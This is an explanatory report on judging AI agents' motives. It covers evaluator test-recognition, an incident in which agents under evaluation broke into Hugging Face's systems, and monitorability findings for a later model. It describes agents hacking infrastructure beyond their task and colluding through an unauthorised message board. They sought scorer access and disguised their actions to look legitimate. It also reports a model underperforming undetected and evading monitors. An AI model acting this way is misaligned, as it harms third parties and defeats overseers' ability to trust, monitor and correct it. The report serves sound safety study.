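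*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* points out that most of the evaluators in that assessment came from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Opus 4.8 was also fairly good at recognising tests, which is different from recognising graders. In testing by the UK AI Security Institute, it distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies 79% of the time, up from 68% for Claude Opus 4.7.

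### Inferring a motive from an incident

Incidents can reveal more than tests about agents' goals, because the agents sometimes give up something of value to pursue them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing answers.

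The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified vulnerability to obtain a "flag", a secret string that proves success. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Many of the agents had been given tasks with these programs, and they looked for another way to pass.

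What the agents wrote is one source of evidence about their motive. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators used AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every motive those 100 expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
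| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that they did not inspect these classifications carefully and that the two leading motives were often hard to separate, since an agent could want other agents' records to learn how the scorer had treated them. The analysis model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

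The agents' conduct is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the tags. Before the attack began, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. An agent whose only goal was to get the flag could have submitted it and stopped. These agents carried on, looking for ways to make their success appear legitimate, because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

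That belief was false. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not review transcripts, and submitting the computed flag would have earned full marks. The agents therefore did what they thought the scorer would reward, even though doing so lowered their actual reward. This resembles the experiments that give a model false beliefs about its grader, except that there was no comparison group of agents with the opposite belief.

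The agents' conduct is also evidence that they were not intent-aligned. Their instructions were to use only the specified vulnerability, and they often wrote that their actions were outside the intended task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

It is less clear that these agents were reward-seekers in the sense used here. Some ended their own runs early in risky experiments that could help only other agents, which a system that cares only about its own score would not do. But many of them thought the scorer had already disqualified them, so they were often giving up less than it seems. One that still had a very large budget agreed after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so the help may have been a learned habit.

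The transcripts do not establish why the agents ultimately wanted a passing score. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model involved. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came mostly from the roughly 1,200 that communicated through an unauthorised message board, so they provide little evidence about the motives of agents that never joined it.

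### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

The investigators could infer this much because the agents tried to disguise their actions from the scorer but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Later models may be harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

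OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and it found no evidence of reasoning concealed in code within ordinary text. But OpenAI's standard evaluations also showed a decrease, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes the model's system card. The Stack quotes the card's description of it as "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

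In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI attributes the drop to better alignment, and its other tests support that. But if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could come from poorer detection. For example, if both models misbehaved equally often but monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would still receive half as many flags.

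Clean transcripts are therefore reassuring only to the extent that a model would reveal its motive in them. If a reward-seeking model reveals its aim in 1% of runs, a reviewer who reads 100 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no sign of it, and one who reads 500 has a 0.7% chance. If the model never reveals its aim, the reviewer can't distinguish it from a model without that aim, however many transcripts they read.

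To estimate how often a motive shows in a model's behavior, developers can plant one and check how often their monitors find it, but a motive that arises in ordinary training may be easier or harder to spot. Redwood Research proposes measuring how well a model can notice an audit and conceal its aims when it does. If a model does both well, alignment assessments should not be expected to catch it even if it is consistently misaligned. Its clean record would then be weak evidence of good motives, though the ability to hide its aims would not show that it is hiding them. A clean record would be more convincing from a model that scored low on these abilities.
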